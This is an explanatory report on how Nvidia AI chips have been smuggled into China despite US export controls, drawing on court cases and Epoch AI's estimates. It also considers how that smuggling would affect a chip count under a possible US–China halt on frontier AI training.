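# Chip smuggling under export controls and the reliability of a later count of China's AI chips

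## What do the export controls forbid, and what would a halt census count?

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers move the chips there without one, using third countries, false paperwork and shell companies (firms with little real business that buy goods to hide the true buyer). This smuggling matters for arms control in artificial intelligence. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop training the most powerful AI models, inspectors would have to count the AI chips on each side, and some of those chips would have been deliberately hidden. No published study appears to measure how past smuggling would affect such a count, so the evidence has to come from estimates of the smuggling, proposals for verifying AI agreements, and the record of inspectors who counted weapons that states had concealed.

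### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Most of the chips in dispute come from the American company Nvidia. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) recounts that Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) began as hardware for 3D visuals in video games. They suit AI because they carry out thousands of calculations at the same time. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes data. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, which engineers can split among many chips running side by side.

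Frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day, takes thousands of AI chips. An Nvidia H100, the company's leading chip in 2023, can do about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. At that speed, a single H100 would take nearly 1,600 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 5,800 H100s working at full speed, and many more in practice, because chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for results from one another. The chips also need very fast connections, so developers gather them into clusters.

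Chips differ so much in speed that a bare number of them means little. The H100-equivalent (H100e) gets round this by expressing any set of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, does the conversion with dense 8-bit operations per second. "8-bit" refers to precision: each number takes up eight binary digits, which is coarse but good enough for much AI work. "Dense" means that the figure leaves out the higher speeds that makers quote for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. For each type of chip the sum is:

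H100e = number of chips × (that chip's dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's dense 8-bit speed)

and a country's total adds up the types. Epoch AI converts 400 A100s, from an earlier Nvidia generation, into 126 H100e, so one A100 counts for about 0.3. The B200 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation, and Epoch AI's figures imply that it counts for about 2.5: a batch of some 24,000 chips, 55% of them B200s, comes to about 44,000 H100e if the rest rank as H100s.

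The H100e measures only arithmetic speed. A chip's performance also depends on how fast it can fetch numbers from memory, and two chips with the same H100e can differ considerably in memory speed. For example, the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory.

### The rules from 2022 to the end of 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. They require a licence to send certain chips to certain countries or buyers, so their effect depends heavily on how readily BIS grants licences. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 scores about 16,000, so dividing a TPP figure by 16,000 roughly converts it to H100 equivalents (H100e).

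Restrictions on Nvidia's high-end chips began in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The general rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on 7 October. It controlled exports of advanced chips and computers that contain them, brought more foreign-made chips under US jurisdiction, and added licence requirements for goods bound for supercomputers in China. BIS (2022) said it wanted to prevent the use of these goods for weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses.

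Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the limits, and on 17 October 2023 BIS tightened the rules to catch them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* reports that the change also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China. A Chinese firm could no longer lawfully buy advanced chips through a foreign subsidiary. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, it did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that owned the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

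In April 2025 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits. Chinese buyers had by then imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI estimates at around 220,000 H100e. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports. The H20s that arrived before April 2025 would be among the easier chips to count later, because they were imported legally and Nvidia had no reason to disguise the sales.

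The next change loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reports. BIS implemented this in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 15 January. BIS had presumed refusal, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A B200, at roughly 40,000 TPP, is far above the limit. Under BIS's conditions (2026) the Chinese purchaser must have export compliance procedures, including customer screening, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes refusal when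 the same chips come from a third country or are transferred within China.

Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 show approvals for about 880,000 chips of this class, granted between December 2025 and May 2026. An approval permits a shipment but does not require one, and China Money Network reports that Beijing has hesitated to buy, so the number that arrived may be much lower.

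The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with renting. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules had "AI". It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, at one site or across linked sites. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s, a small fraction of what the training run above would need. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (the redirecting of chips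 from the declared buyer or country to another), with an exception for companies headquartered in the US. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule.

In practice, the rule requires sellers to find out who the end users are. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including whether Chinese parties own or control them directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not supply the information, the exporter has to resolve that before shipping. BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To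 Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the regulations. The dispute gives operators who thought their rentals were lawful some reason to be guarded about their records.

No later rule had followed by early December 2026, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies its chips' location and identity. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports.

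All these rules bind the people who ship chips or control access to them. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so a smuggled B200 can change hands there without much secrecy while paperwork outside China still lists it as being somewhere else. Smuggled chips are those physically moved into China in breach of the controls, which excludes chips that a Chinese company rents in Johor, regardless of what the November rule now requires of whoever rents them out.

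### What a halt is, and what inspectors would count

A halt is an agreed stop to training AI models above a stated size. The size would probably be a number of operations, like the 10^26 in the example above. The United States and China have no such agreement. If they made one, each would want some assurance that the other was keeping it. Chips are the natural thing to watch because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of them. A trained model is a file, which anyone who has it can copy and move in secret.

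A halt census is the count of each party's AI chips that inspectors would make at the start of a halt. Each government would presumably first declare its chips by type, number and place, and inspectors would then check the declaration by visits and against other evidence, such as production and sales records. They would want to know whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the chips it lists are there, and complete, meaning that it leaves out no chips that should be on it. Both terms come from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

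A declaration of AI chips can be correct but incomplete. Suppose a country has ten chips and declares eight, each with a serial number and an address. Inspectors visit the addresses and match every number. However carefully they check those addresses, they will not find the other two chips, which are in a warehouse the declaration omits. A declaration can also be complete but incorrect, for example if it lists all ten chips but gives an old address for one that has since been sold. An H200 that enters China under licence and then passes to a second owner could easily cause this kind of error without any smuggling.

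The unit of measurement also matters. If the eight declared chips are A100s and the two in the warehouse are B200s, the inspectors have seen 80% of the chips but only a third of the computing power, about 2.5 of 7.5 H100e. The example is fairly realistic, because smugglers have every reason to favour the fastest chips. Epoch AI cites Financial Times reporting that the B200 was the chip Chinese buyers sought most in mid-2025.

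### How smuggling could spoil the count

The argument that past smuggling would make a halt census unreliable has four links:

1. Export controls give people a reason to hide chips.
2. Hiding leaves the chips outside the records that inspectors would use.
3. The gap in the records lasts until a halt begins.
4. The gap is large enough to matter.

If any one of them fails, the census may still be unreliable, but smuggling will not be the cause.

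The best-supported claim so far is that export controls give people a reason to hide chips. Epoch AI argues that the tightening of October 2023 and the H20 restriction of April 2025 each increased the incentive to smuggle, and that grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the H20 restriction. We would expect this if the rules were driving demand, but it is one reversal over a few months, and new chips were reaching the market in the same period. Importers may also differ in whom they hide chips from. An importer of B200s has to deceive Nvidia and the US government and has little to fear from a Chinese court. Since Beijing restricted H20 imports, a company that brings in H20s may want to hide them from its own government as well. A cooperative Chinese government could perhaps find the B200s by asking, but it would have to search for the H20s.

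Smuggling rarely removes a chip from the paperwork. A server that leaves a Malaysian data centre for Shenzhen remains on Nvidia's books as a sale to Malaysia, so the world total is right but the division between countries is wrong. Inspectors with access to the Malaysian site could in principle notice that the server is missing, a trace they would not have for a chip made secretly in a Chinese factory. How much smuggling distorts the count therefore depends on which records the inspectors see and whether third countries take part.

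Chips fail, and owners replace them with faster ones, so a hidden A100 from 2023 will matter less each year. But a steady flow of newly smuggled chips would keep the gap open. Governments could close some of it before a halt by offering owners a safe way to register their chips.

People are likely to disagree most about whether the amount of smuggling is large, because that depends on what it is compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a wide range on either side. That is far more than the 5,800 H100s in the example above, but it may seem less decisive next to everything else inspectors would not know about China's stock, including how many chips its own factories have made. The danger also depends on where the chips are, since one undeclared cluster could train a frontier model, but the same number of chips scattered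 among many small buyers could not do so without much further work.

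## How have banned chips reached China?

Most public knowledge of chip smuggling comes from criminal cases, and most of those are unfinished. In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations, Business Today reports, and prosecutors in Taiwan have also brought a case. An indictment or criminal complaint sets out what prosecutors think they can prove, so it deserves more trust than an anonymous tip to a newspaper, but defendants are presumed innocent unless they plead guilty or a court convicts them. Two of the American cases, against a Texas reseller and a broker who worked with the server maker Supermicro, have led to guilty pleas.

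An export of AI chips leaves several records: an order with the buyer's name, shipping papers with a country and a description of the goods, labels and serial numbers on the hardware, and a report from anyone who later checks that the chips are where they should be. Each of the court cases depends on at least one of these records being false. Investigators can sometimes use the accurate records to correct the false ones.

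### The Supermicro case

The largest case by value involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers, the computers that house AI chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three arranged for an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The servers often went from the United States through Taiwan to the company, which sent them on to China. The controlled chips in the indictment are Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor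 pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company ordered, though some reports treat it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors explicitly place about $510 million worth in China, all from the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Those weeks came just after Washington restricted the H20, though the Justice Department's release does not connect the two. The true amount that reached China may well be higher. Epoch AI quotes a passage in which prosecutors allege that the company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China, so it uses a range from half the total, $1.25 billion, to all of it.

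The defendants and executives of the Southeast Asian company allegedly prepared papers that presented it as the end user, so Supermicro's books showed a sale outside China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants later set out thousands of non-working replicas in place of the servers, including for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. By then the real servers were in China. The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas, with serial-number labels on them, for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. An inspector who compared serial numbers with the sales list could therefore have found a match for machines that had left the country. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it succeeded.

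Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The authorities have not disclosed the terms of his agreement with prosecutors. His plea is evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how much of the $2.5 billion went to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, published after 13 November, still described the allegations as unproven. Chang is a fugitive.

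Supermicro itself is not a defendant. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that the company said in August 2026, after an independent review, that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry, which is also investigating the company, complained on 13 November that its cooperation had been limited, which Supermicro disputes.

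### Resellers in the United States

The best-established case is much smaller. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Perhaps a third of that reached China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors estimate the value of those chips at about $50 million, and Epoch AI cites a figure of 1,776 chips from the plea agreement. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since together they imply a price of about $28,000 a chip.

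KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei describing Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Hao Global bought from a supplier in North Carolina, and one early shipment went to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Nearly every shipping record was wrong. The named buyer was not the true customer, the chips were sent on from their first destination, and the papers described them as ordinary computer servers or adapter parts. Hsu, who pleaded guilty, was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026.

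Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly dealt with the same Hong Kong logistics company. In Gong's case, workers in US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's name on the labels with that of a made-up brand. Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled goods and told them not to reveal that the goods were going to China. Agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment from New Jersey warehouses.

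In the most recent American case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) lists three counts over servers allegedly worth more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the servers contained A100s and H100s. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui gave American manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies to send the servers on to China. The charges have not been tested in court.

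One of Lui's orders shows how accurate export paperwork can still mislead. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes 27 servers that Lui allegedly bought for $7.6 million and sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list correctly gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination. A co-conspirator then told a Malaysian official in writing that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China, which the export paperwork did not show. At that order's price of about $280,000 a server, $300 million would buy a little over 1,000 servers.

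Prosecutors have brought several smaller cases, and in most of them a nominal buyer in a third country or in the United States stood in for the Chinese customer:

- **ALX Solutions, California.** EIN Presswire's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* carries the official account. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang founded ALX shortly after the 2022 controls began, and it made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. At least one carried a false description of the chips. Prosecutors charged the pair in August 2025.
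- **Janford Realtor, Florida.** Prosecutors say that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li set up a sham property company as a front. An Alabama distributor acquired the hardware legally and sold it to that company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that 400 A100s reached China through Thailand and Malaysia and that law enforcement disrupted two further attempts. The arrests came in November 2025.
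- **Zheng, Kelly and English.** The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* alleges that the three ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. Of these, 600 held controlled chips. The seller's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second attempt failed too. Prosecutors filed complaints in March 2026.

The last of these attempts failed because the company looked closely at its customer and turned down the order, which was larger than everything Hsu tried to export. This suggests that a false buyer is not always hard to spot.

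Payment records were often a better guide than shipping papers to who was buying the chips. Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. ALX received nothing from the firms to which it claimed to be exporting, but companies in Hong Kong and China paid it, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. Earthmade received $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024, although its customers were supposedly data centres. An auditor with only the sales ledger cannot see these discrepancies, which an investigator can find by demanding bank records.

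### The Keelung case in Taiwan

The prosecutors' office in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, alleges that a network sent 74 servers containing Nvidia chips to China and tried to send another 56, which the Coast Guard seized in May 2026. Tom's Hardware identifies the chips as B300s, a newer relative of the B200. Most of the details come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried. Together, the two batches match the 130 servers that Nvidia had approved for sale to a local infrastructure provider.

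The nine defendants include an Nvidia manager whom the indictment identifies only by the surname Chang (not Supermicro's Steven Chang). Prosecutors call the manager the network's "core figure". They say that Chang helped win Nvidia's approval for the sale although the provider lacked the data-centre space to install the servers. They also say that the provider lacked the money, that a Chinese entity paid, and that Chang deliberately concealed this. As in Texas, the records misrepresented the buyer, but more subtly. The provider was a real company with real executives, several of whom prosecutors have also charged, and only its claim to be the user was untrue.

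Taiwan had not yet aligned its export rules with those of the US, so its prosecutors are using other local laws. Chang faces up to five years in prison for forgery and breach of trust, in the first known prosecution of an Nvidia employee over chip diversion. The case is before a district court, which has not reached a verdict. Nvidia says it investigated and found no sign that its employee knew of the diversion. It raised its objections with political officials in Taipei, who replied that they had no role in the proceedings.

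### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies computing power from data centres in Malaysia, is the most famous suspect. Its case is also the least settled. The US government is conducting a criminal investigation, but no one has been charged, and the company denies wrongdoing.

The suspicion about Megaspeed comes from a gap between the number of GPUs it imported and the number Nvidia initially found. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia looked for this hardware in 2025, it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, leaving about 50,000, or 37%, missing. Nvidia later told Bloomberg that it had visited separate warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it declined to say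 how many servers it had seen or when they would be installed.

Nvidia's explanation is possible. A company that buys chips faster than it can build data centres will have some in storage, and customs figures count chips when they arrive, whether or not they are ever switched on. But Nvidia's statement does not confirm this, because a warehouse visit without a published count cannot show that 50,000 GPUs were there. The Supermicro indictment is another reason for caution, because prosecutors describe warehouses of servers that were not what they appeared to be. Epoch AI's model allows for both possibilities, with a range for the number of chips Megaspeed diverted that starts at zero.

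The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline, drawn from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice Departments issued on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* quotes the departments' promise to pursue Megaspeed "for any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether any did.

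The June "no sell" listing may not have ended the supply. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the listing, and that chips including Blackwells and H200s were sent on to China. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. If so, the listing did not block all sales to the company.

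Nobody has been charged after more than two years. Singapore returned Alice Huang's passport in February 2026 after concluding that it did not have enough evidence to charge her, and she is now in Beijing. That conclusion counts somewhat in Megaspeed's favour. But Bloomberg reported that a phone call from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led Commerce's export control bureau to pause its own inquiry and pass the matter to the Justice Department by the end of 2025. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry says it repeatedly tried to work with the Americans during that period and received little response. Because the two investigations were so poorly coordinated, the lack of charges is weak evidence that the chips are all in Malaysia.

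Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its server purchases and whether servers it shipped to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters that the chips never entered Singapore, according to The Korea Times. The buyer and the hardware were therefore in different countries from the start. This is legal, but a list of sales by customer's country would have put 136,000 GPUs in the wrong place even if none had been smuggled.

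Some reporting links Megaspeed to the Supermicro investigation. Berman, in *Super Micro Extends DOJ-Probe Selloff as Nvidia, Nasdaq Slide*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Justice Department is examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang helped smuggle Supermicro products. Epoch AI concludes that Megaspeed does not appear to be the unnamed company in the Supermicro indictment, because Megaspeed seems to have bought directly from Nvidia and from another server maker.

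### Purchases and shipments in the open record

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, searched Chinese procurement documents and Southeast Asian trade data. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

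These sums are far smaller than those in the indictments. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of a single server in Lui's alleged order. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and its procurement search covered about six months. But its findings show small lots passing through many hands, a different kind of trade from Supermicro's.

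Chips that have disappeared from American records can still appear in records inside Asia. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes Chinese contracts that name the hardware, often within large orders for many products. The sellers are frequently regional resellers without a licence to sell Nvidia goods. The false record is probably an earlier one, based on what a previous owner told the manufacturer. C4ADS does not trace each chip to its first sale, so for most of them nobody outside the trade can say which document was wrong.

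Some of these purchases may not involve smuggled chips, because the chips could have been imported before the controls covered them. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, was awarded a contract for four A100s, which China imported lawfully before the 2022 controls. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s in a tender it had not yet awarded, and Nvidia sold that chip to China lawfully until the 2023 tightening.

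### Nvidia's position

For years Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion. According to Bloomberg, as cases accumulated he began playing down its importance and stressing the duties of other companies in the supply chain. After the seizure in Taiwan, for instance, he called on Supermicro to improve its checks. By December 2026 he accepted that smuggling was happening.

After Lui's arrest, Nvidia called chip smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and that large and complex systems need both. This is probably a real handicap for anyone who wants to connect thousands of chips. But Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price,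 which suggests that buyers in China still find them useful.

Nvidia disagrees with some officials about what should count as a warning sign. In both the Supermicro and Keelung cases, prosecutors allege that the buyer could not have housed what it ordered. Asked about such buyers, Nvidia said that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". This argument has some merit, because honest data-centre companies also order chips before their buildings are ready, and a rule against it would hurt them. However, Nvidia earns money on each sale and loses little if the chips are diverted, so its judgement of which customers look suspicious is not neutral. The company says that its work with law enforcement has led to prosecutions, and it has promised more checks on customers' sites after delivery.

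### Who received the chips, and did Beijing direct the trade?

Court papers give far more detail about middlemen than about end users. The Supermicro release refers only to customers in China. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went to a company in Thailand and then to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI quotes press reporting on a broker, "William", who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. In the cases related to Hao Global, prosecutors mention employees of a Chinese AI company but do not name it. The universities and institutes that C4ADS lists are the only documented end users, and they bought the fewest chips.

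The strongest allegation of state involvement is in the Lui case. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI official, says in the Justice Department's release that Lui allegedly sold the Chinese government "hundreds of millions of dollars' worth" of American technology. The Los Angeles Times attributes the same claim to the indictment, while Kovar and Bloomberg describe only buyers in China. Even if a court accepts the claim, the government may have bought the technology without organising the smuggling. Prosecutors in the Hao Global case declined to speculate about whether any foreign government was involved.

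Other hints of Chinese state involvement are weaker. SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Li, one of the Florida defendants, allegedly bragged that his father did the same kind of work for the Chinese Communist Party, but he could easily have said this to win business. US officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, but no one has charged her, and the Chinese government has dismissed the claim. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, but this is far from proof that Beijing controls the company.

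No public case shows the Chinese state directing the smuggling. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the Megaspeed investigation by accusing Washington of abusing export controls, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore's Megaspeed*. Some state bodies have bought restricted chips, and the authorities let dealers sell them openly, so Beijing has benefited from the trade without needing to run it. If the state has only bought chips and allowed their sale, it may have no list of where they went.

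## How many chips have been smuggled?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Investigators know only about the shipments they have found, and neither Beijing nor the dealers publish figures, so the available totals come from models that start with known cases and estimate the rest. Epoch AI published the most detailed model in April 2026. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If its assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

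The median estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100e through lawful imports and domestic production, so smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the country's AI computing power at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top.

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain outside China and then be sold inside China. Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips at each of these two points, and the estimates should roughly agree because they cover the same chips. Each estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input from a range the researchers chose, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result.

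### From alleged cases to a total

The estimate from outside China, which Epoch AI calls the diversion side, starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. The list excludes attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two unresolved cases make up almost 90% of that total, Supermicro with 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed with 111,000. The other cases, including Hao Global, total about 30,000 H100e.

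The alleged total could be too high because some allegations are false or exaggerated, and too low because some smuggling never comes to light. Epoch AI corrects for both:

total smuggled = alleged total × share of allegations that is accurate ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that prosecutors or journalists have learned of. With Epoch AI's middle values of 80% for accuracy and about 25% for detection, the estimate is 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 900,000 H100e. But the model's median estimate for diversion is only about 530,000.

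Most of the difference comes from discounts that Epoch AI applies to individual cases before this sum. It counts between half and all of Supermicro's alleged $2.5 billion, which is 70,000 to 141,000 H100e. It counts between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, which is zero to 111,000 H100e. The midpoints are about 106,000 and 55,000. Adding 30,000 for the other cases gives 191,000, and 191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 is about 610,000. The remaining difference of 80,000 would disappear if the simulation usually counted Megaspeed at around 30,000 H100e instead of 55,000, which would be reasonable for a case without charges.

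The detection rate matters far more than these discounts. The table repeats the sum at four rates, keeping accuracy at 80%.

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 H100e count | Total after case-by-case discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The discounted column runs from 190,000 to 1.5 million, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone can produce nearly all of that spread. At 80% detection, the two corrections cancel out, and the total equals the number of chips that prosecutors and journalists have already alleged were smuggled.

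The main text of Epoch AI's report gives this input a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a note gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the range in the note. Modellers often describe an input that could vary several-fold with a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where doubling and halving are equal steps. Its median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which is 24.5% for the note's range and 28% for the main text's. The discrepancy hardly affects the median, but lowering the top rate from 80% to 60% raises the smallest total by a third.

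### Counting the sellers in China

The resale-side estimate starts from the market inside China, where dealers advertise banned chips fairly openly. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI adapted this method from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

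Grunewald and Fist based their number of sellers on a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that found about 70 online. Their own search of three Chinese websites found a similar number. They allowed for the true number to be about half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150. For sales per seller, they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The middle values on a lognormal scale are about 75 sellers and 1,570 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips a year.

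Some Chinese companies arrange their own imports without these sellers. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market, with a range of 57% to 96%. Dividing 118,000 by 0.82 gives about 144,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI chose a high share partly because every known diversion case involved middlemen. This is weak evidence, because companies that smuggle for their own use don't need to advertise and are harder for journalists to find.

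For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when Washington was restricting the H20. The Financial Times had reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch AI's median estimate from the resale side, for the whole period to the end of 2025, is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

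The interval is so wide partly because it comes from multiplying two ranges, the number of sellers and the sales per seller. The lowest values of both would put the 2024 market under 8,000 chips, and the highest would put it at 1.8 million. The width also depends on whether sellers' volumes are assumed to vary together. The interval would be unrealistically narrow if each seller's sales varied independently, because high and low guesses would cancel out across 75 sellers, and unrealistically wide if all sellers shared a single average, because nothing would cancel. Epoch AI used a mixture of the two assumptions.

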